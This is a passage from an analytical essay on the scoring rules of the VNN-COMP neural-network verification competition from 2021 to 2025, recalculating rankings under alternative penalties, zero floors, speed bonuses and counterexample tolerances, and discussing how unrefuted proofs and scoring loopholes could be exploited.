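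Marabou's first three wrong answers on verivital each lowered its total score by 14.2 points. The fourth lowered it by the remaining 5.7, and the other 22 had no effect. Debona had 478 points on nn4sys before penalties, so five wrong answers brought its score there to zero and the other seven had no effect. nnv's seventh wrong answer on verivital also had no effect. In all, 30 of the 56 wrong answers on scored benchmarks did not change any verifier's total.

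Counting negative scores as zero weakens the penalty as a deterrent. With 10 points for a correct answer and −100 for a wrong one, a guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. On verivital, 53 of the 60 properties held, or 88%, so reporting "holds" every time lost points, as nnv's score of −168 shows. But the floor raised that score to zero, so nnv did no worse than a verifier that skipped the benchmark. A verifier with no points on a benchmark can guess on every instance there without lowering its total.

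Such guessing could even have earned points in 2021. Brix and colleagues point out that if a benchmark contains no violated properties, nobody can refute a program that immediately reports a proof for every instance. The cifar10_resnet benchmark came close to this. Its designers had left out images that a standard attack could break, and no verifier earned points for a counterexample there. A program that reported "holds" on all 72 instances without examining the networks would have earned at least 720 points, against 623 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Because negative scores on other benchmarks counted as zero, its total would have been at least 100, more than nnv, NV.jl, RPM or DNNF received. Without that rule, it would have lost several hundred points on the violated properties in marabou-cifar10 alone.

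There is no sign that any team exploited the floor in this way. Marabou's false reports of violations look like the result of a bug, since most properties on verivital held and guessing "violated" would have lost points on average.

The floor of zero had the same effect on Agate in 2026. On acasxu_2023, its first six wrong answers cancelled the points from 85 correct proofs, and the other 40 did not lower its score further. Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong answers for Agate across the main track and a total score of 0.

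## 2022: counterexamples must be submitted and checked

In 2022 the organisers began requiring a verifier that reported a violation to save the violating input in a standard file format. They used these counterexamples to settle disagreements, so a majority of verifiers could no longer outvote the only correct one. If the counterexample was valid, the verifier that reported the violation was marked correct, and any verifier that reported a proof for the same instance was marked wrong. If the counterexample was missing or invalid, the marks were reversed. Müller and colleagues list this requirement among the improvements that the 2021 edition had suggested.

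Eleven verifiers entered. There were 13 scored result tables, so the highest possible total was 1,300.

| Place | Verifier | Total | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1274.9 | 723 | 227 | 1 (file missing) |
| 2 | MN-BaB | 1017.5 | 585 | 227 | 0 |
| 3 | VeriNet | 892.4 | 526 | 228 | 0 |
| 4 | nnenum | 534.0 | 319 | 196 | 0 |
| 5 | CGDTest | 408.4 | 304 | 101 | 41 |
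| 6 | PeregriNN | 399.0 | 287 | 191 | 0 |
| 7 | Marabou | 372.2 | 302 | 148 | 1 |
| 8 | Debona | 222.9 | 203 | 138 | 0 |
| 9 | FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | VERAPAK | 98.2 | 111 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 | AveriNN | 29.1 | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The organisers presented the results on 31 July. In August, VNN-COMP (2022) named the top three on its website and asked readers to help audit the result files. The final report lists the same top three.

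### What the new rule caught

The 48 wrong answers fell on 46 instances. CGDTest, a newcomer from the University of Waterloo and the company Borealis AI, gave 41 of them. The table of individual instances by Müller and colleagues shows that 29 of these 41 were on properties that the organisers classed as holding, so CGDTest must have claimed a violation there without a valid counterexample. Only 12 were on properties with a known counterexample, although Müller and colleagues stress that CGDTest often reported a proof where other verifiers had counterexamples.

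Voting would have given the same verdict on 44 of the 46 instances, and odd-one-out would have done so on 42. The four exceptions are listed below. The published table marks wrong answers but doesn't show what the verifier reported, which was probably "proof" in the second and third rows.

| Benchmark | Reported a proof | Reported a violation | Judged wrong in 2022 | Voting | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
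| vggnet16-2022 | α,β-CROWN | CGDTest | CGDTest | ignored | ignored |
| cifar-biasfield | CGDTest, VERAPAK | three verifiers | CGDTest, VERAPAK | same | ignored |
| mnist-fc | CGDTest, VERAPAK | seven verifiers | CGDTest, VERAPAK | same | ignored |
| collins-rul-cnn | CGDTest | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN | ignored | ignored |

In the 2022 disputes, a single verifier's counterexample never overruled the majority. The 2022 verdicts are better founded than those of 2021, but a majority vote would have produced nearly the same ones.

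### The counterexample that was not saved

The last row shows the only case where the rule penalised the wrong verifier. The benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, contains networks that estimate how long a machine part will last. On one of its 62 instances, α,β-CROWN reported a violation, CGDTest reported a proof, and no other verifier returned a result. α,β-CROWN had found a counterexample, but the competition version did not save it to disk, so the organisers deducted 100 points from α,β-CROWN's score.

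After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team supplied the counterexample, which showed that the property was violated. Müller and colleagues noted the correction in a footnote but left the penalty in place, and they did not penalise CGDTest for its false proof. CGDTest even earned 12 points for it. Its score of −984 on this benchmark consists of 43 answers scored as correct, at 12 points each, minus 15 penalties. It had only 42 counterexamples there, so the 43rd answer is the false proof.

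None of this affected the ranking. CGDTest was so far below zero on the benchmark that it scored 0 either way. If α,β-CROWN had saved the file, it would have scored 724 points there instead of 612, for a total of 1290.3. The penalty was still a reasonable application of the rule, since every team knew it had to submit the file. It is harder to defend giving CGDTest points for an answer that the organisers knew to be false.

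### Proofs that no rival refuted

False proofs still earned full points if no rival refuted them, and CGDTest's results show how much this can matter. CGDTest, which its team describes as a testing algorithm, starts from a random input and changes it step by step until it meets a set of constraints. As described, this search cannot prove that a property holds for every input, but the organisers credited CGDTest with 304 proofs, more than Marabou or PeregriNN. It seems to have reported a proof whenever it found no such input.

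The running times fit this explanation. The cifar-biasfield benchmark tests whether an image classifier withstands smooth changes in brightness. CGDTest received credit for 71 proofs on its 72 instances, and each took between 3.0 and 3.7 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 257 seconds to prove one of those 71. The remaining instance had a counterexample, and CGDTest got it wrong. VERAPAK, from Utah State University, received credit for the same 71 proofs and made the same error. Its competition version tested points on a grid and did not check the inputs between them.

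Most of these answers were probably true. α,β-CROWN proved 69 of the 71 properties with a method that can prove them, so unless it was also wrong, at most two of the credited proofs were false. The evidence is weaker for cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet, a benchmark of larger image classifiers. On its 98 instances, CGDTest was credited with 95 proofs and gave three wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN had 69 proofs. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which a standard attack succeeded, so other verifiers had little chance of refuting CGDTest's other 26 claimed proofs.

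A program that examined nothing could have done better still. If it had instantly reported "holds" on every instance, it would have been fastest or joint fastest each time, and would have had these points on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Refuted | Points for always answering "holds" | Actual winner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carvana-unet-2022 | 72 | 0 | 864 | 468 |
| nn4sys | 152 | 0 | 1,824 | 1,799 |
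| cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet | 98 | 3 | 840 | 813 |
| cifar-biasfield | 72 | 1 | 752 | 736 |

It would have won all four. It would also have earned at least 85 points on oval21, where only one of 30 properties had a known counterexample, for a total of at least 485, enough for fifth place.

Marabou's record on oval21 is also somewhat suspect. It answered 20 of the 30 instances, and its 19 credited proofs each took either about 4.3 or about 6 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed more than nine minutes for two of them. Such uniform times suggest a fault, though α,β-CROWN proved at least 15 of the same 19 properties. Marabou's other answer, on the one property with a known counterexample, was wrong.

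Brix and colleagues propose that a certain share of the properties in every benchmark should be violated, at least on average, so that a verifier that always answers "holds" would score badly. They also suggest a separate category for programs that only search for counterexamples, to encourage stronger attacks, which would make it possible to test more "holds" answers.

### Equal points for every counterexample

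The organisers also stopped distinguishing between easy and hard counterexamples. Every correct one now earned 10 points, even if a simple attack could find it. On ACAS Xu, for example, nnenum found 47 counterexamples in both 2021 and 2022. Before speed bonuses, they were worth 218 points in 2021, because 28 were easy, and 470 in 2022. The organisers did not count ACAS Xu towards the 2022 ranking.

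The 100-point penalty and the speed bonus stayed the same, except that easy counterexamples now earned the bonus too. On rl-benchmarks, a set of small control networks, α,β-CROWN was fastest or joint fastest on all 296 instances, 103 of them with counterexamples, and collected 592 points for speed.

Teams could choose from five machines, up from two. VeriNet used one of the new ones, which had 32 processors and a GPU, a combination that several teams had wanted in 2021.

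### Why subtract the start-up time?

The organisers kept subtracting each verifier's start-up overhead, a decision that Müller and colleagues attribute to the discussion of the rules before the contest. They regard the corrected times as closer to real use than the raw ones, because the competition restarts the program for every instance. In a real application, someone would typically start the program once and check many properties before closing it.

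The argument is sound if a benchmark represents a long series of similar checks. It is weaker for someone who wants one answer about one network, because they also have to wait for the tool to start. In 2022, MN-BaB's overhead was 8.2 seconds and Marabou's was 0.2 seconds.

In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues call the process of measuring the overhead flawed and say that it adds noise. They would rather give a verifier a batch of properties at once, so that it starts up only once and needs no correction. They add that a time limit for the batch would reward verifiers that recognise an instance they can't solve and move on, whereas a limit per instance makes it best to keep trying until time runs out.

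The flaw may have affected VeriNet's times in 2022. After its measured overhead of 3.4 seconds was subtracted, VeriNet still took between 3.5 and 3.7 seconds on each of the 59 collins-rul-cnn instances it solved, while nnenum settled most of them in under one second. On rl-benchmarks, VeriNet's corrected times were mostly below 0.2 seconds. This looks like ERAN's problem from the year before, when one overhead figure was used for two ways of starting the tool, although some real work on the collins networks could also explain it. VeriNet got no speed bonus on collins-rul-cnn. A full set of bonuses there would have added 16.2 points to its total, far too little to catch MN-BaB.

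### 2022 under four other rules

Since all correct answers were worth 10 points, the published tables give the speed bonuses exactly, and no ranges are necessary. CGDTest had 731 points on cifar-biasfield, with 71 correct answers and one wrong one:

731 − 71 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 121 points for speed

The table below applies this to all 13 benchmarks. The last column keeps the speed bonus and the zero floor but raises the penalty to 150 points, the figure the organisers later adopted. The numbers in brackets are places.

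| Verifier | Published | No speed bonus | No penalty | No zero floor | Penalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1274.9 (1) | 1282.0 (1) | 1256.5 (1) | 1274.9 (1) | 1268.0 (1) |
| MN-BaB | 1017.5 (2) | 1048.1 (2) | 994.1 (2) | 1017.5 (2) | 1017.5 (2) |
| VeriNet | 892.4 (3) | 964.1 (3) | 867.5 (3) | 892.4 (3) | 892.4 (3) |
| nnenum | 534.0 (4) | 554.5 (4) | 533.4 (5) | 534.0 (4) | 534.0 (4) |
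| CGDTest | 408.4 (5) | 401.3 (6) | 632.4 (4) | −150.8 (11) | 354.9 (7) |
| PeregriNN | 399.0 (6) | 442.4 (5) | 399.0 (7) | 399.0 (5) | 399.0 (5) |
| Marabou | 372.2 (7) | 389.4 (7) | 402.3 (6) | 372.2 (6) | 355.0 (6) |
| Debona | 222.9 (8) | 230.0 (8) | 222.9 (8) | 222.9 (7) | 222.9 (8) |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 (9) | 100.0 (9) | 100.0 (10) | 100.0 (8) | 100.0 (9) |
| VERAPAK | 98.2 (10) | 90.9 (10) | 141.9 (9) | 98.2 (9) | 80.6 (10) |
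| AveriNN | 29.1 (11) | 33.8 (11) | 29.1 (11) | 29.1 (10) | 29.1 (11) |

The order of the top three never changes, and their margins are wide. Without the speed bonus, α,β-CROWN falls short of the maximum score of 1,300 only because of the counterexample it did not save. With that file, it would have led or tied for the lead on every benchmark.

CGDTest, by contrast, loses fifth place under each of the four changes. Without the speed bonus, PeregriNN finishes 41.1 points ahead of it. CGDTest had earned its bonuses by answering quickly on cifar-biasfield, where its score falls from 99.3 to 87.1. PeregriNN was correct but slow on several benchmarks. It had earned no speed bonus on collins-rul-cnn, where its score rises from 77.0 to 91.8.

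Without the penalty, CGDTest passes nnenum to take fourth place by 99.0 points. It also wins cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet and cifar-biasfield, the two benchmarks where it appears to have reported a proof for every instance. Marabou passes PeregriNN by a little over three points because it no longer loses 34.4 points for its single wrong answer on oval21. VERAPAK passes FastBATLLNN by 41.9 points, mostly because of its grid-tested "proofs" on mnist-fc.

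Without the zero floor, CGDTest drops to last place, 179.9 points behind AveriNN, and the six verifiers that had been below it each move up one place. CGDTest scored below zero on four benchmarks, where the floor removed 559.2 points of losses. Because of the floor, 18 of its 41 wrong answers had no effect on its total.

With a penalty of 150, CGDTest loses its remaining points on three more benchmarks and falls to seventh. PeregriNN is then fifth by a clear margin, but Marabou is sixth by only 0.08 points, less than one second-place speed bonus on cifar-biasfield. A penalty of 109 would have been enough to put CGDTest behind PeregriNN, though at 108 it would still have been ahead. With the penalty unchanged, one more valid counterexample to any of CGDTest's proofs on cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet would also have put it behind PeregriNN, because it would have lost at least 13.5 points and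 its lead was 9.4.

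## 2023 and 2024: a heavier penalty and no reward for speed

The organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150 for the 2023 edition and have kept it there since. Seven teams entered in 2023, which had ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones, and eight teams entered in 2024.

In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) write only that the penalty had "increased compared to 2022", and the 2025 and 2026 reports repeat the remark without giving a reason. The increase may have been a response to CGDTest, which finished fifth in 2022 with 41 wrong answers. A penalty of 150 would have put it seventh.

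### How sure a verifier has to be

A verifier that can't settle an instance can give no answer, for 0 points, or take a chance. If p is the probability that the organisers accept the answer, a guess earns on average

10 × p − 150 × (1 − p) points

This is positive if p is above 150/160 = 15/16, or 93.75%. With the old penalty the threshold was 10/11, or about 90.9%. One wrong answer used to cancel ten correct ones and now cancels fifteen. (This holds only while the verifier still has points to lose on the benchmark.)

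The calculation matters for doubtful proofs. Suppose a verifier has searched for a counterexample, found none, and run out of time before its bounds settled the question. The property probably holds, so reporting a proof is tempting. But since only a rival's counterexample can expose a false proof, the verifier can afford to be less sure than 93.75% that the property holds. If the property is false with probability q, and rivals refute a false proof with probability r, the guess pays as long as q × r is below 1/16, or 1/11 under the old penalty:

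| Share of false proofs that rivals refute | Confidence needed, penalty 100 | Confidence needed, penalty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.9% | 93.75% |
| Half | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| One in five | 54.5% | 68.75% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The heavier penalty matters most where rival tools find counterexamples to some false proofs but miss many, and it has no effect where they never find one. On vit_2023, the benchmark of small image-recognition transformers, nobody submitted a counterexample in 2024. Yet the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition version could give false proofs there, because Marabou used the commercial solver Gurobi for part of the problem, and Gurobi sometimes wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. The scoring rules alone would not have caught this fault, although the benchmark's final table has no row for Marabou.

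A verifier can run the organisers' check on a counterexample before submitting it, so it can know whether the counterexample will pass, except when rounding differences matter at the very edge of a property. A team that runs this check and writes the counterexample file correctly has little reason to fear the penalty for falsely reporting a violation, but in 2024 two teams wrote the file incorrectly.

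### When the speed bonus ended

Müller and colleagues still list the speed bonus among the 2022 rules, but it was gone by 2024. Every verifier that answered correctly within the time limit then got the same 10 points, and the column for fastest answers in the result tables contains only zeros.

The organisers most likely dropped the bonus in 2023, in the same revision that raised the penalty. The remark about the penalty compares the 2024 rule with 2022, not 2023, which suggests that the organisers wrote this part of the rules for the 2023 edition and reused it. Brix and colleagues introduce the new rule with the words "As opposed to previous years", but this doesn't show that the change came in 2024, because Kaulen and colleagues use the same words in the 2025 report, when the bonus had been gone for at least a year.

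### Should speed count?

The case against the speed bonus had grown over two editions. ERAN had lost 62 points in 2021 because of a wrong overhead figure, and the choice of machine affected who came first on easy instances. The machine problem would have returned in 2024, when four teams chose a machine with 64 processors and no GPU, and the other four chose one with 32 processors and a GPU. The bonus had also made little difference at the top, since removing it leaves the first three places of 2021 and 2022 unchanged once ERAN's overhead is corrected.

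Without a reward for speed, though, the points don't reflect very large differences in running time. On one ACAS Xu property in 2024, nnenum finished in 2.31 seconds and NeVer2, a verifier from the universities of Genoa, Sassari and Kent, took 112 seconds. Both earned 10 points. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who has to repeat a check every time they retrain a network.

Speed can also separate verifiers that solve the same instances. Five of the 12 benchmarks in the main 2024 ranking had two or more verifiers tied for first. On ACAS Xu, nnenum finished 10 points behind α,β-CROWN because it missed one counterexample. But it was usually a second or two faster on properties that hold, even after subtracting each verifier's overhead, so the old speed bonus would probably have put it first.

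Speed is still one of the organisers' aims. Ladner and colleagues say the 2026 competition compares verifiers on two things, scalability and speed. Konstantin Kaulen entered the minimal verifier SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks on which simple methods run faster than elaborate ones. Such cases are visible only in the running times, because the scores do not reward speed.

A short time limit is another way to reward speed. The team behind CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proposed a benchmark for this purpose in 2024. Its 180 instances share 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds each, while ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds per instance. A verifier that needs a minute gets no points on a 30-second instance, but a fraction of a second affects the score only when a run ends close to the limit. This measures speed more crudely than a bonus does, but more reliably. Its weakness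 is that whoever proposes the benchmark, often a competing team, also chooses the limit. CORA scored 0 on this benchmark in the published ranking, so its team did not benefit from choosing the limit.

### What start-up time still decides

The organisers continued to measure each verifier's start-up overhead after dropping the bonus, but used it only to adjust the time limits. This matters most on benchmarks with short limits. One of them is safenlp, in which small networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Each instance has a limit of 20 seconds. With the overheads measured in 2026, an unadjusted limit would have left these verifiers with very unequal working time:

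| Verifier | Overhead in 2026 (seconds) | Working time left out of 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Vibecheck | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| PyRAT | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| NNV | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| ACT | 10.9 | 9.1 |

ACT would have had less than half as much time as nnenum. Adding each verifier's overhead to its time limit gives all of them the full 20 seconds.

In 2024 NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, took 23.5 seconds to start, longer than the whole time limit on safenlp. Because the adjustment gave it extra time, it still solved 331 of the 1,080 instances there and scored 30.6. Without it, NNV would have scored 0 on that benchmark but still come fifth overall.

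The 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports describe the correction in two ways. One passage says that the organisers subtract the overhead from the running time, and another says that they use it only to adapt the time limits. The first passage also appears in the report for 2022, when the corrected times decided the speed bonuses. Without those bonuses, both descriptions give the same scores. If a run takes t seconds, the overhead is o and the limit is T, then t − o ≤ T is the same condition as t ≤ T + o.

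They differ for anyone who reads the published running times. The times that Brix and colleagues print for 2024 still include the overhead. α,β-CROWN, for example, took about 7.0 seconds on most of the ACAS Xu counterexamples, which is exactly its measured overhead. Subtracting the overheads changes the order considerably, as the first ACAS Xu property in the table shows:

| Verifier | Published time (seconds) | Overhead (seconds) | Difference (seconds) |
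|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| NeVer2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| CORA | 12.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 9.9 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| PyRAT | 7.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Marabou | 8.1 | 1.1 | 7.0 |

CORA has the longest published time but the third-shortest after correction. NeuralSAT's overhead of 0.3 seconds looks too low. NeuralSAT took more than four seconds on the easiest of the first 46 properties, and the organisers measured its overhead at 3.2 seconds in 2026. The method uses a tool's shortest run on any instance as its overhead, so one unusually short run would be enough to distort the estimate. If that happened here, NeuralSAT got about three seconds less working time per instance than it should have.

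### Two tracks

In 2024 the organisers also split the competition into a regular and an extended track, based on participants' votes for benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants went into the regular track, and those with at least one vote went into the extended track. Every benchmark got a vote, so all were scored.

The regular track had 12 benchmarks and a maximum score of 1,200. The extended track had nine scored tables and a maximum score of 900. It had nine because the organisers scored two versions of a power-grid benchmark separately. On eight of the nine, only two verifiers earned any points. α,β-CROWN was always one of them, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was the other on seven of the eight.

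Every benchmark has the same weight, so without the split, nine benchmarks that most verifiers cannot handle would turn much of the ranking into a count of supported network types. But the split also lets competitors decide which tests count towards the main result, and they have reason to prefer benchmarks that their own programs can solve. In 2024 the extended track at least made the consequences visible, since PyRAT's 398.5 points there would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

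### The results of 2024

The proofs, counterexamples and wrong answers in this table are those of the regular track:

| Place | Verifier | Regular total | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Extended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 | 1,292 | 993 | 0 | 900.0 |
| 2 | PyRAT | 1000.8 | 870 | 890 | 0 | 398.5 |
| 3 | Marabou | 751.0 | 690 | 704 | 403 | – |
| 4 | nnenum | 572.5 | 643 | 755 | 2 | 72.2 |
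| 5 | NNV | 530.0 | 428 | 308 | 0 | – |
| 6 | NeVer2 | 262.3 | 322 | 526 | 0 | – |
| 7 | CORA | 251.7 | 501 | 327 | 101 | – |
| 8 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 489 | 0 | 281 | 46.4 |

α,β-CROWN led or shared the lead on all 21 benchmarks, so it has the highest possible total in both tracks.

The organisers counted 787 wrong answers in the regular track, compared with 58 in all of 2021 and 48 in 2022. Marabou gave 402 of these on safenlp alone, and all but three of the rest came from NeuralSAT and CORA, which had problems with their output format. The increase doesn't show that the heavier penalty failed, because a penalty can discourage a team from guessing but can't prevent bugs the team doesn't know about.

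Marabou gave wrong answers on safenlp both for properties that hold and for properties that are violated, so its errors had either more than one cause or a single cause that affected both. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 421 proofs and 659 counterexamples. Marabou had 300 correct proofs and 375 correct counterexamples, and left only three instances unanswered. At least 118 of its 402 wrong answers must therefore have been reports of violations on properties that hold. Running the network on each supposed counterexample would have exposed these before submission. At least 281 other wrong answers must have been on violated properties, where Marabou either reported a proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

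On safenlp, Marabou earned 6,750 points for correct answers and lost 60,300 to penalties. Just 45 wrong answers would have been enough to bring its score there to zero.

NeVer2 may have had wrong answers that the table does not show. On tllverifybench, a benchmark of 32 instances, the organisers credited it with 23 proofs and nine counterexamples. Five other verifiers each found 17 counterexamples. Since 23 and 17 add up to eight more than the number of instances, at least eight instances have both an accepted proof from NeVer2 and an accepted counterexample from a rival. The two can both be right only if the counterexample met the property only within the numerical tolerance that the organisers allowed. The scoring may also contain an error. If the eight proofs were false, NeVer2 should have scored −960 points on this benchmark instead of 320. Its total would then be 162.3, and CORA would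 take sixth place.

### 2024 under other rules

The recalculated totals below use the published counts unchanged, including NeVer2's. Without speed bonuses, the points can be calculated directly from the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Places are in brackets.

| Verifier | Published | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | No zero floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 (1) | 1200.0 (1) | 1200.0 (1) | 1200.0 (1) |
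| PyRAT | 1000.8 (2) | 1000.8 (2) | 1000.8 (2) | 1000.8 (2) |
| Marabou | 751.0 (3) | 821.6 (3) | 753.7 (3) | 255.2 (6) |
| nnenum | 572.5 (4) | 598.9 (4) | 581.3 (4) | 572.5 (3) |
| NNV | 530.0 (5) | 530.0 (5) | 530.0 (5) | 530.0 (4) |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 (6) | 262.3 (8) | 262.3 (6) | 262.3 (5) |
| CORA | 251.7 (7) | 374.6 (7) | 251.7 (7) | −694.5 (7) |
| NeuralSAT | 0 (8) | 429.3 (6) | 21.4 (8) | −4004.1 (8) |

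Going back to a penalty of 100 doesn't change any tool's place in the ranking. The increase took 8.8 points from nnenum, nearly all of them for one wrong answer on linearizenn. Only one of that benchmark's 60 instances has a counterexample, and nnenum got it wrong. It scored 73.3 there, and would have scored 81.7 with the old penalty and 98.3 with none.

Marabou keeps third place whatever the penalty, as long as negative scores count as zero. If they counted in full, its score on safenlp would lower its total by 495.8 points and drop it to sixth, 7.1 points behind NeVer2. The same rule had kept Marabou in fifth place in 2021.

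The extended track's rankings stay the same under all of these rules. NeuralSAT ranks last of the four verifiers with points, and its 11 wrong answers in that track were all on a traffic-sign benchmark where it had no points to lose.

### NeuralSAT's four possible places

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, finished last in the regular track with 489 correct proofs. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. Brix and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT and CORA wrote theirs in a slightly different format from the one expected, so the scoring script treated correct answers as wrong.

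The counts support this. On every benchmark, NeuralSAT received no more penalties than there were properties with known counterexamples. The two numbers are equal on four benchmarks (collins-rul-cnn, cora, metaroom and tllverifybench), as one would expect if NeuralSAT had found every known violation and lost 150 points for each.

The teams had no warning of the penalties, because the "sat" and "unsat" answers they saw when they submitted their verifiers looked right, and the organisers ran the full scoring script only later. The organisers published the original ranking, with NeuralSAT in eighth place, and added an appendix with corrected results, in which it is second. The penalised answers in the original results could also be counted as no answer or as correct.

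| Treatment of the penalised answers | NeuralSAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, −150 points (published ranking) | 0 (8) | 251.7 (7) |
| No answer, 0 points | 429.3 (6) | 374.6 (7) |
| Correct, 10 points | 724.9 (4) | 445.9 (7) |
| Organisers' corrected results | 1113.1 (2) | 439.5 (7) |

Counting all 101 answers as correct gives CORA nearly the organisers' corrected total. The same change leaves NeuralSAT 388.2 points below its corrected total and in fourth place, behind Marabou, so the format error cannot explain all of NeuralSAT's rise to second.

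Most of the missing points must come from dist-shift, linearizenn, nn4sys and safenlp, four benchmarks for which the original tables list no NeuralSAT results. NeuralSAT had results on the other eight benchmarks, which can contribute at most 800 points, so at least 313.1 of its 1113.1 points come from these four. The organisers may have run a newer version of NeuralSAT, since they titled the appendix "Results After Tool Updates", or the script may have dropped its results on these benchmarks the first time. The second explanation fits dist-shift and nn4sys, which NeuralSAT's team had listed among the benchmarks it entered, but the team had not listed linearizenn or safenlp.

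This affects how far second place can be trusted. If NeuralSAT produced all those answers in the original run, the corrected ranking is the right one. If its team repaired more than the file format after the deadline, fourth place is the fairer comparison, because the other teams did not get the same chance. Eighth place is the least informative of the four, because it reflects a formatting mistake far more than NeuralSAT's ability to verify networks.

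In the extended track, the corrected results raise NeuralSAT from 46.4 to 70.9 points, exactly the gain from counting its 11 traffic-sign answers as correct. This leaves it 1.3 points behind nnenum. Even after the corrections, adding the two tracks together would have put PyRAT second with 1399.3 points and NeuralSAT third with 1184.0, so the order of these two depends on which benchmarks the participants voted into the regular track.

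Brix and colleagues announced three remedies: a clearer description of the format, a run of the full scoring script at submission, and a score of 0 instead of −150 for files that the script cannot read. They wanted to hear from participants before adopting the last one, since it also has disadvantages. It would do little to encourage guessing, because a report of a violation earns nothing without a valid counterexample. But the organisers would have to distinguish an unreadable file from a readable one whose input does not violate the property. In the second case, a penalty is justified because the verifier has made a false claim about the network.

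## 2025: one set of runs, two published rankings

In 2025 the organisers ran each verifier once and published two rankings of the results, with different verifiers in fifth place. The rankings differ in how strictly a counterexample had to violate the property. Kaulen and colleagues explain that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine where a verifier found them, but not when the organisers reran the network to check. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier editions.

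Eight teams submitted verifiers, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, worth up to 1,600 points in total, and the extended track had nine. The organisers presented the results in July and announced the final report on the VNN-COMP website on 22 December.

### Why two machines can disagree

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds 0.004 and gets 1.00 again. If it works from right to left, it first gets 0.008 and then rounds 1.008 to 1.01. If a property requires the output to stay below 1.005, the order of addition determines whether the same input violates it.

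Real networks use more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but one output can depend on millions of additions and multiplications. Ladner and colleagues write that the differences arise from different orders of evaluation and different implementations of the same network operation. Szász and colleagues had designed networks to exploit such differences, but in 2025 the differences affected the scores on ordinary benchmarks.

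When the organisers ran a counterexample, it had to violate the property exactly under *zero tolerance*, but could miss by up to 0.000001 under the *small tolerance*. In a digit-reading network, for example, a wrong digit normally has to score at least as high as the correct one, but the small tolerance allowed the wrong digit to score up to 0.000001 lower.

A tolerance prevents a good counterexample from being rejected because of a rounding difference. But as Ladner and colleagues point out, a property can hold exactly and still have a counterexample once the tolerance relaxes its conditions. A verifier that correctly proved the original property would then appear to be wrong.

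### The two rankings

| Verifier | Zero tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (1) | 1600.0 (1) |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (2) | 1360.1 (2) |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (3) | 1218.5 (3) |
| CORA | 987.2 (4) | 954.6 (4) |
| NNV | 796.4 (5) | 697.3 (6) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (6) | 740.8 (5) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (7) | 529.0 (7) |

NNV leads nnenum by 56.1 points under zero tolerance and trails it by 43.5 under the small tolerance. The official ranking uses zero tolerance, so NNV placed fifth. The extended track's results are the same in both lists and include no wrong answers.

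### How proofs became wrong answers

No verifier gained a counterexample from the small tolerance. α,β-CROWN has 1,082 in both lists, NeuralSAT 1,055 and NNV 354, and the other four counts are also the same. What changed was the number of wrong answers:

| Verifier | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, small tolerance | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safenlp, 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | soundnessbench, 18 |
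| NNV | 0 | 19 | cifar100, 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | soundnessbench, 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | metaroom, 2 |

For example, on instance 2 of cifar100, a benchmark of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each reported a counterexample within nine seconds, while NNV reported a proof after 76 seconds. Under zero tolerance, each of the four tools earned 10 points. Under the small tolerance, the three counterexamples still earned 10 points each, but they now refuted NNV's proof, so NNV lost 150 points.

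Both lists therefore seem to use the same lenient check to award points for counterexamples, and to differ only in which counterexamples can refute a proof. The check for points may have allowed misses of more than 0.000001. On dist_shift, a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN earned points for seven counterexamples, but the small-tolerance list marks only three instances as violated.

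Under zero tolerance, contradictory answers could thus both earn full points. This happened most often on safenlp, the sentence-classification benchmark, where SobolBox earned points for proving 382 properties and rivals earned points for counterexamples to the same properties. Something similar may explain NeVer2's disputed proofs on tllverifybench in 2024.

On safenlp, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each had 647 counterexamples, NeuralSAT had 645, CORA 644 and nnenum 636. For the 382 properties that SobolBox claimed to have proved, none of these counterexamples passed the exact check. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to differences in the network's output, but these cannot easily explain so many failures, because it seems unlikely that every verifier stopped within a millionth of the threshold on all 382 properties.

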